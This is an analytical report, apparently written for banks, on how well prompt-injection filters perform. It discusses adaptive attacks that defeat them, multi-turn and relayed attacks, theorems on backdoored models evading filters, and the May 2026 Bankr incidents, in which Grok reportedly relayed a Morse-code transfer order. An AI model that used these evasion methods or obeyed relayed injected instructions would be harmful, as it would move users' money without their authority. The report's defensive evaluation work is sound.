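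The AgentDojo column is the most informative because other researchers wrote that benchmark. The 14.5% came from texts in which GPT-4.1-mini mistook ordinary data for a task, which GPT-5-mini rarely did. PromptSleuth has more trouble when the attacker's task resembles the permitted one. The researchers' example is an instruction to book the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest. The plumber's invoice with a changed account number would probably be just as hard to detect.

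Liu tested a simpler judge by giving two small open models the user's request and one tool result, then having them classify whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two simulations, fewer than the best of the trained classifiers.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four versions of the instructions with one model on 10,054 texts. Recall for indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. A bank that buys such a filter should therefore ask whether the vendor can change the instructions without notice.

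Stronger models still raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests detection on web pages. Among the leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate, between 3.77% and 4.84% depending on how the page was presented. The researchers also gave fifteen models the same pages during an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when its only job was to look for attacks. A separate check can therefore be worthwhile even if a bank uses the same model for both jobs.

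### Azure, Bedrock and Model Armor

Liu left out the cloud providers' filters because they are closed products. The comparisons that include these filters come from less neutral testers. Alice, which sells a competing filter, published one such comparison in 2025. Another, the undated leaderboard *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, ranks GuardionAI's product first.

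| Filter | Alice: recall | Alice: false positives | GuardionAI: recall | GuardionAI: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 27.3% | 2.8% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 46.3% | 9.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Google Model Armor | Not tested | Not tested | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| The tester's own filter | 82.6% | 5.4% | 84.6% | 16.3% |

A vendor can choose attacks that its own product handles well, even unintentionally, because it often collects the same kinds of text for training and testing. The figures for Azure nevertheless agree closely. Those for Bedrock differ by a factor of eight in recall and more than thirty in false positives, which different sensitivity settings could explain.

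The consultancy Wavestone reports far better results in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, where the filters from AWS, Google and Microsoft each blocked between 95% and 97% of prompts. A filter can reach such a figure by blocking nearly everything, so the figure is of little use without a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. Recall ranges from 6% to 97% for products of the same type, so a bank cannot use a figure from any of these tables as an estimate for its own service.

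### How long a check takes

A filter adds to the customer's wait unless the bank runs it in parallel with the model. Addagada timed Semalith and Llama Guard 3 on the same graphics card, and GuardionAI's leaderboard lists response times for the cloud services. Wang, Zhang and Gu timed complete calls to OpenAI's servers for PromptSleuth.

| Filter | Typical time for one check |
|---|---|
| Semalith v1.4 | 11.6 ms |
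| Llama Guard 3 | 387 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 169 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 381 ms |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 445 ms |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 1.78 s |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 13.6 s |

Typical times don't reflect the slowest checks, and one in ten Model Armor checks took longer than 1.5 seconds. Much of PromptSleuth's time is spent on the model call itself, since even a trivial question took 1.54 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 5.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini. PromptSleuth's more accurate version would add more than two minutes to an agent's job with ten tool calls if it checked them one after another.

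Semalith's 11.6 ms is the time it takes to check one text of at most 256 tokens. The 15,000-token bank statements from the earlier example would split into 78 pieces of that size, with consecutive pieces overlapping by 64 tokens. Semalith takes 42 ms to check a batch of 32 pieces, so it could check all 78 in about an eighth of a second. A small classifier is therefore fast enough to check long documents.

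### Precision at a million texts a day

Suppose a bank's filter checks 1,000,000 texts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and has 90% recall. These inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the effect of scale. If π is the share of texts that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is 0.0001 and r is 0.9. The filter catches 90 attacks a day in every row:

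| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would need over 330 hours a day, the work of about 40 people. If the bank blocked flagged texts automatically instead, it would block about 10,000 legitimate texts a day to stop 90 attacks. That may be acceptable if the filter only removes one payment reference from a summary, but it would be hard to accept if the filter rejects loan applications.

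Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, tested a filter for text about self-harm. Its precision was 98.1% on test data, about half of which concerned self-harm, but only 30.2% on 20,000 entries from the logs of a language-model service. Precision fell even though the false-positive rate also fell, from 1.77% to 0.37%, partly because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. The reported rates imply that only about 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned it. The filter caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. Distribution shift also hurt the filter's performance, with recall dropping from 96.0% to 36.0%.

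For half of its alarms to be real, the bank's filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless text in 11,000. Few published tests are large enough to establish that. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which Addagada uses) is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For Semalith's 208 texts, this gives a limit of 1.8%, and for the 1,533 harmless τ-bench results on which Prompt Guard 2 raised no alarm, it gives 0.25%. To lower the limit to 0.009%, a bank would need to test nearly 43,000 harmless texts without a false alarm. That is about an hour's traffic in this example, so the bank could measure the rate on its own texts far more precisely than any published test does.

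The number of attacks will vary from day to day. If someone sent an injected payment reference to 10,000 customers, attacks would make up about 1% of that day's texts, and precision at a 1% false-positive rate would rise to 48%, as in the earlier example. But the 90% recall figure would not reliably predict how many of these attacks a trained classifier would catch, because it gives identical texts identical scores and would catch either all 10,000 or none.

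### Why ordinary banking language looks like an attack

Banking messages often contain instructions. A bank's letter may ask the customer to disregard an earlier notice, confirm her details or keep a code secret. A customer may ask the bank to ignore her last message and send the money to a new account. Prompt injections also give instructions, and they use many of the same verbs. Banking messages also often concern passwords, payments and urgent deadlines.

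Researchers have measured the effect of such wording with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other filters, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, raised more false alarms as the number of these words increased, though neither exceeded 4%. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. Each group had only 113 prompts, so one false alarm changes the rate by almost a percentage point.

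*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly because they contained language that resembled instructions, such as descriptions of system commands in technical documentation.

Some false alarms occur on text that contains no instructions. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has been updated, and PIGuard gives it the highest possible score, 1.00. The format of the data causes some of the false alarms. AgentDojo returns records as a list of field names and values, much as a bank's database might. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall at the default threshold hardly changed. A bank could also remove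 the field names from the copy of a record that it sends to the filter.

Retraining on real false alarms can help more. Zhang and Ren had people review texts from the service's logs that their self-harm filter had flagged, then added the false alarms to its training data as a separate category. On the log data, precision rose from 30.2% to 82.2% and recall from 36.0% to 93.3%. The new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other data. A bank that runs its own open classifier could retrain it in the same way on the payment references and customer messages it wrongly flagged.

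## How filters perform when attackers adapt to them

A filter's recall on a fixed test set is the share of attacks in that set that it caught, but an attacker doesn't have to use any of those attacks. The attacker needs one text x that the filter scores below its threshold, s(x) < t, and that the model acts on. A recall of 99% means that the filter scored 1% of the attacks in the test set below the threshold. It doesn't measure how long someone would need to write a new text that meets both conditions.

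An adaptive attacker sends a text, sees how the defence responds, rewords the text and tries again. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector with a ten per cent better score on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for such an attacker to evade. It cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that tested eight published defences against indirect injection. Adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

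### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model to resist, four are filters, including Google's Model Armor, and two run a hidden check on whether a text has changed the model's behaviour. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

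Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change to the text would affect the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send texts but gets numerical scores back. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final answer or verdict. The researchers also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A bank has more reason to care how much work an attack takes, since most fraudsters will give up on one that costs more than it earns.

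The researchers tested the four filters in AgentDojo, the simulated agent environment that Liu also used. They chose 80 scenarios from its office and travel tasks and left out the banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for today's agents. A program built around a language model wrote attack texts and revised them based on earlier results, making up to 800 attempts per scenario. It received the filter's score and verdict on every text.

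These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The attack success rates count scenarios, so the adaptive attacker scores a success if any of his attempts works:

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
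| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, although their detailed figures show exactly 90% for two of the three. The filters mostly delayed the attacker, who needed a median of 13 attempts without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one, excluding scenarios where the attacker never succeeded.

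PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 71% of scenarios. It resisted better than the other three filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard in place. That fits Liu's finding that PIGuard flags nearly a third of AgentDojo's harmless data. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would hold if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless out of context, so a stricter threshold would have caught them only by also raising more false alarms.

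With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter, so a bank that ran only that test could not have used the results to choose a filter. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, 75% with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but not the filter scores, and nobody told them that a defence might be running. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario that the program tried once. The best individual who attempted all 29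 succeeded in 75%.

In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent protected by Prompt Guard 2, compared with 9.3% without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned elsewhere in the contest. The filter did not visibly reduce successful attacks by participants, who did not know it was there.

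Nasr and colleagues still call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A bank will probably receive many of these, for example when someone copies a stock phrase from a website into a payment reference.

### Ten attempts at 10% each

Suppose each attempt gets past the filter and works with probability p = 10%. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

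1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 65%

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once by the seventh attempt. If the chance of success per attempt were 1%, he would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent. A trained classifier that has blocked a text will block it again however often the attacker sends it. Some targets are also much harder than others. Suppose the attacker has no chance on half of the tasks a bank's assistants perform and a 20% chance per attempt on the other half. The average is still 10% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen task is now 45%. If attacks always worked on one task in ten and never on the rest, ten attempts would do no better than one.

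An attacker who learns from each attempt is more likely to succeed eventually. If the chance of success rose by two percentage points with each attempt, from 10% on the first to 28% on the tenth, the attacker would succeed at least once 88% of the time. A 10% success rate on a single attempt is therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from 10% to nearly 90% over ten attempts, and only a test with repeated attempts can narrow that range.

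Anthropic published a test with an adaptive attacker in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which cites Nasr and colleagues on the false sense of security that fixed test sets give. An attack program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In another test, the model operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

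Anthropic repeated both tests with its probes, which are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to four. The probes helped the older Claude Opus 4.8 less in the computer-screen test. Successful attempts fell from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the attacker succeeded in eight of the 14 scenarios with probes and seven without. Although the difference of one scenario could easily be chance, a filter can block a good share of attempts without protecting any additional scenarios.

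Safeguards also become less effective as an attacker makes more attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Hidden scores and limited attempts

A bank can withhold much of the information the attack program had. An attacker who sees his prompt's filter score fall from 0.93 to 0.88 knows that his last change helped, but if he sees only a refusal, he cannot tell how close he came. The bank can withhold a little more by wording refusals the same way whether they come from the filter or the model. It cannot hide the outcome from a direct attacker, though, because he reads the assistant's answer.

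Tests of MELON, one of the twelve defences, give a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same tool call. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it with a program that was given no information about the method, and succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one open-weight model. When the program was given full details of the method, it succeeded in 95%. Secrecy therefore prevented some successful attacks, but too few for a bank to rely on it.

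Limits on attempts can do more if they count flagged messages per customer rather than requests per second. The attacker in the AgentDojo test needed a median of 46 attempts against the most resistant filter. At one message every ten minutes, 46 attempts take less than eight hours and would never trigger a limit on requests per second. Suppose instead that the bank suspends a customer's access to the assistant after three flagged messages, and that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of succeeding and otherwise raises a flag. The attacker's chance of success before the suspension is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 65% for ten attempts.

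With five accounts, the attacker would have at least 15 attempts and a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. But a bank checks its customers' identities, so he would need a stolen or invented identity, or an accomplice, for each extra account. Public chatbots that require only an email address have no comparable barrier.

The rule also suspends innocent customers. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 20 messages a month has about a 0.1% chance of three false flags, if the flags are independent. A bank with a million such customers would wrongly suspend about 1,000 of them every month. The true number could be higher, because someone whose usual wording triggers the filter will probably trigger it repeatedly. The bank could have staff review these cases instead of suspending access automatically.

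Anthropic similarly calls the assumptions in its own tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its system and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. But failed attempts can be detected only if they leave a trace, and the INFUSE results suggest that one that passes the filter and then fails against the model may leave none.

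### Rehearsing on another system

J. Patel is in a weaker position than a direct attacker. He sends his payment reference to a stranger and cannot see her screen, so he learns nothing if the attack fails. He could open an account at the same bank, send money to himself and ask the assistant about the payments, but the bank would then have his identity and a series of odd payment references in its records.

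The attacker could also test his prompts outside the bank's systems, where the bank keeps no records. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or Protect AI's classifier, run it privately and see its scores, and cloud providers sell their filters to other customers too. If the bank uses a standard filter with its default settings, hiding the scores in its own app achieves little. A classifier that the bank has retrained on its own messages would be harder to imitate.

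Rehearsed attacks vary widely in how well they work on the real target. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest often worked on the other models too. *CounterSteer* (2026) found much lower rates when it replayed submissions from a public challenge on models they had not been written for. With the scenario's two warnings in the prompt, 7.0% succeeded. The rate stayed near 7.0% with either warning alone and rose to 25.4% with both removed.

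In those replays without the added defence, between 90% and 97% of the successful attacks on two unrelated models imitated the formatting that separates messages and tool calls in a model's context. Texts that relied on encoding or obfuscation succeeded about 0.4% of the time. A legitimate payment reference does not need message formatting, so a bank could use a simple rule to remove that formatting before the text reaches the model.

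Both studies measured transfer from one model to another, but J. Patel also has to get past a filter. *MUZZLE* (2026) is closer to his situation. Its attack program developed injections against web agents without such a filter, and the researchers then ran 817 page observations containing those injections through several detectors, including Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and DataSentinel. The detectors performed poorly overall, although all had scored nearly perfectly in their developers' own evaluations. The attack program had received no feedback from the detectors, so hiding their scores would have made no difference.

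### Two filters in a row

A bank might buy a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If an attack has to pass filters A and B, the chance that it passes both is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose each filter misses 100 of the same 1,000 attacks. The combined result depends on how many attacks appear on both lists:

| Attacks that both filters miss | Combined miss rate | Relation between their errors |
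|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | Unrelated |
| 60 | 6% | Strongly related |
| 100 | 10% | Identical |

The two miss rates multiply only in the first row. In the last row, the second filter adds only cost, delay and possibly more false alarms. If each filter flags 1% of harmless texts and these errors are unrelated, the pair flags almost 2%.

Filters of the same type are likely to miss similar attacks. Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all small classifiers from one family of language models, and their training data is similar. Some products even use the same classifier, so a bank that combined LLM Guard with Vigil would be running Protect AI's twice.

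Even when two filters' errors are unrelated, they give limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of passing needs ten attempts on average, and one with a 1% chance needs 100. That increase would help a great deal against J. Patel if he could not test his attempts beforehand, but very little against an automated attacker with private copies of both filters. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, although they give no separate success rates for the combinations.

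*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, so that a change that evades one does not automatically evade the next. Anthropic applies a version of this idea in its auto mode, where probes inspect incoming text and a separate classifier inspects outgoing tool calls. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. For Claude Opus 5, the number fell from 11 to zero. By the formula used earlier for Semalith, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. Anthropic does not report results for each layer alone in this test, so it is unclear whether the layers' protection multiplied or one layer blocked most of the attacks.

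The second layer also needs a tool call to inspect, and the phishing message in Blue41's test was simply part of the assistant's answer.

### Newer filters

Some developers now test their own detectors against adaptive attacks. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that performed consistently against three attack programs that adjusted their prompts using feedback from the model and the filter. One of those programs got 93% of its prompts past Prompt Guard. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack made its detector miss only slightly more injections.

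These results are encouraging, but in both cases the developers tested their own filter against existing attack methods. DataSentinel's developers had done the same and reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it in every case with an attack tailored to its design. A bank should give more weight to tests by outsiders trying to break the product. It should also ask for the false-positive rate at the same setting. The highest-scoring general model in *BrowseSafe++* wrongly flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of harmless web pages.

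A filter that looks only for known secrets has withstood a long attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations over hundreds of rounds, trying to extract secrets that the researchers had given to a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary application code that checked each reply before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This check was much easier than judging whether a text is an injection, because the researchers knew in advance which secrets to look for. A bank could similarly check replies for other customers' account numbers, but not for every possible phishing message. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to test stricter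 rules outside the model against adaptive attackers.

A general filter may never be complete. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed limits to what a finite set of rules can prove. It shows that some prompt will always defeat the guardrails, but it does not provide a method for finding one, so it does not determine how much work an attacker would need.

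Vassilev's practical aim is to make that work require more resources than attackers have. He recommends that firms search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the harm and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A bank that hires testers can measure its progress towards this aim by recording how many attempts and hours they need for their first success, then repeating the exercise after each update to the filter or model.

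## Attacks that a filter cannot recognise or never sees

Adaptive attackers search for wording that the filter scores below its threshold, but some attacks work without that search. The filter may pass the text because the same words would be legitimate from someone else, or the text may reach a model by a route where the bank has no filter.

### One sentence, four writers

Suppose a bank's accounts department uses an agent to pay the bank's suppliers, and the agent receives the sentence "Please pay this month's invoice to the new account." The right response depends on who wrote it:

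| Writer | How the sentence arrives | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager, who approves supplier payments | Typed after logging in | Prepare the payment |
| Branch manager, who does not | Typed after logging in | Refer it to the accounts manager |
| Supplier that has really changed banks | Note on an invoice | Refer it to the accounts manager |
| Fraudster posing as the supplier | Note on an altered invoice | Refer it to the accounts manager |

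A filter that scores only the wording gives all four cases the same score s(x), so any threshold blocks all of them or none. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the cases.

Suppose the sentence arrives 1,000 times: 940 times from the accounts manager, 10 from the branch manager, 40 from honest suppliers and 10 from fraudsters. The best possible estimate from the wording alone is a 1% chance that each one is an attack. If the filter also had a record of which sentences came from invoices, its estimate for those would rise to 20% (10 of 50), but it still could not tell a fraudster from an honest supplier that has changed banks.

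When someone without the authority to redirect the bank's money asks an agent to do so, the agent can refer the request to someone who has that authority. This includes requests from a branch manager who lacks the authority, even if her login is genuine. Careful accounts departments followed rules like this long before language models, because fraudsters sent altered invoices to human clerks too.

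To apply such a rule, software needs a record of who authorised what, and many agents don't keep one. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that agents often leave the user's permission in ordinary language somewhere in the conversation. They designed a scheme in which an agent's provider deposits money and pays the user if the agent breaks a stated promise, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. A program checks the agent's logged actions against the promise.

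On three benchmarks, the program detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. After the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security-relevant details as separate data, the figure rose to 79.8%, while the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. In their design, each approval covers one exact action, so permission to send a particular email to Alice does not extend to another recipient or a changed message, however the agent came to propose it. The program runs after the agent has acted, so it would help a customer claim compensation for a bad payment but would not stop the payment.

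### Requests spread over several turns

An attacker can also split a request into steps so that none looks unusual alone. A lender's agent might open an applicant's income file, summarise it, and email the summary to an address the agent has never used before. Staff ask for each of these steps every day. To stop the attack, a filter that checks one message at a time would have to block a request that looks ordinary, and by the last step the text it checks may no longer include the file name.

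Banks have met this problem in payment fraud, where a single card purchase may look normal and ten in five minutes do not. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, applied the same approach to agents. Their detector runs before each tool call and scores the whole session so far. If S₁:ₜ is the sequence of inputs and actions up to turn t, the risk score is

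rₜ = f(g(S₁:ₜ))

Here g turns the history into 42 numbers, called features, and f is a small model that turns those numbers into a score. Two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges. The software allows the action if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. In between, it can disable some tools or ask the user to confirm. The features fall into five groups:

| Group | Features | Examples |
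|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 11 | Length, suspicious keywords, attempts to override instructions |
| Session | 8 | Repeated attempts, refused actions, changes of subject |
| Tool | 6 | Which tool the agent proposes to use, and whether it fits the request |
| Context | 6 | Whether outside text or sensitive files are present |
| Trajectory | 11 | Rising risk from turn to turn, a new email recipient, turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out |

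The model f is built with XGBoost and adds up the outputs of 180 small decision trees. Fraud teams widely use XGBoost on this kind of tabular data.

Yu and colleagues found no public collection of labelled multi-turn attacks, so they generated 12,000 artificial sessions from templates and held back 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. There were four types of attack. The first read a sensitive file and then emailed it out. The second did the same after some harmless web searches. The third moved gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools, and the fourth read several sensitive files in quick succession before sending anything.

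| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 100% | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text classifier, current turn only | 100% | 15% | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Text classifier, last three turns | 99% | 55% | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 90% | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The researchers computed precision and recall after every turn, so missing the first turn of an attack lowers recall even if the detector flags the second and stops the session before any harm. This is how the detector stopped 92% of attacks with 66% recall. It ran on an ordinary processor, while the text classifiers needed a graphics card to run a language model with four billion parameters.

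The trajectory features alone stopped 87% of attack sessions, while all 42 features stopped 94% in the same comparison (the main results give 92%). But the test favoured the trajectory features. A session counted as an attack if it combined reading a sensitive file with sending data out, or ran a privileged command without authorisation, and one of the trajectory features measures the gap between reading a sensitive file and sending something out. The researchers also acknowledge that they deliberately spread the signs of each attack over several turns, so a classifier limited to one turn was bound to do badly. The keyword rules, which recognised the names of sensitive files, stopped 68% of attacks with almost no overhead.

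None of the data came from a bank, and none of the attacks were adapted to evade the detector. The detector measures the gap between reading a file and sending it only within a single session, so an attacker might read the file in one session and send it in the next. If harmless and attack turns were about equally common in the test, 90% precision and 66% recall imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. At the earlier rate of one attack in 10,000 texts, a bank would get roughly 1,100 false alarms for each attack it caught. It would do better to ask for confirmation when a score falls in the middle range than to block so many customers.

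The approach still suits agents with tools, because it checks the action an agent is about to take as well as the text. It is much less useful against an attack like Blue41's bank transfer, which involved no tool call.

### When the model understands more than the filter

A filter normally has to run faster and cost less to run than the model it protects, so it is usually a smaller model. Normalising text undoes only the disguises that the filter's developers thought of. The larger model may be able to decode others, such as a rare language or a meaning pieced together from hints spread across a long document. The filter can detect only that such text is unusual, and blocking all unusual text would also block many messages from honest bank customers.

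Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models this gap cannot be closed. Their main theorem applies to any program G that produces sufficiently varied innocent prompts. For each such G, there exist an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

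The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A well-known design squares a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 7 × 11 = 77, a start of 2 and ten squarings, the sequence runs 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and powers of 2 repeat after every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps when N is 77. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker only needs to compute 2⁴ = 16. Because 77 is easy to factor, real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long. They also use far more squarings.

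The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the prompt's choice of words. A language model picks each word partly at random, so G′ can use the puzzle in place of the random numbers and still produce a prompt that reads like any other from G. M′ recovers the puzzle from the words, spends the time needed to solve it, and follows the instruction. A filter with less time than the puzzle requires cannot detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

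The theorem therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot use the model's full parameters while in service. The theorem is about a purpose-built model, M′, which Ball and colleagues concede may behave in a contrived way. Nothing in the proof implies that Gemini or Claude would search a customer's message for a hidden puzzle and solve it.

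Two further theorems remove the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that cannot break standard cryptography. One requires the model to share a secret key with the attacker, and in the other the attacker uses a public key tied to the model. In practice, either would mean a backdoor, which is a reason to care where a model comes from but has little to do with the J. Patel two-cent example.

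Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their result is artificial by citing a 2016 theft, in which thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a fair warning against treating any filter as a guarantee. But most payment references that a bank will need to catch contain no cryptography. Like Vassilev's proof, the theorem rules out a perfect filter but doesn't measure how often ordinary injections evade ordinary filters.

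The paper also reports a similar result for filters on a model's output when the harm in an answer is hard to judge. When harm is easy to determine, an output filter is trivial to build, according to the paper. For example, a filter can easily check whether a payment goes to an account on an approved list, but it is hard to judge whether a business plan quietly excludes certain clients.

### The Bankr incidents of May 2026

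Software can also accept an attacker's text because another AI system has repeated it. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose bot, Bankrbot, makes trades and transfers that people request in plain language, including in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also replies to people on X.

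On 4 May, an X user reportedly asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026). The decoded message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from Grok's wallet to another, and Bankrbot reportedly made the transfer. The tokens were worth about $200,000 according to the database, and $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Both entries draw on press reports rather than independent investigation, and the OECD marks its summary as AI-generated.

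The attack would have been hard for a filter to detect at either end. Grok received a request to translate Morse code, which is harmless in itself. Bankrbot received a clearly worded transfer order, which is the kind of request it was built to carry out. A filter on the attacker's messages to Bankrbot would have found nothing, because the order came from Grok's account.

A rule based on the message's source would have stopped this attack, and Bankr once had one. The Insider's Russian-language report, *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, says that an earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that Bankr had not carried the block over to the latest version. Bankr added a block again after the attack, and its developer said that 80% of the money had been returned.

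A second incident followed two weeks later, and reports often treat the two as one. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to repay its users. The Merkle (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, estimates the losses at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says that nobody had confirmed a total, that some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000.

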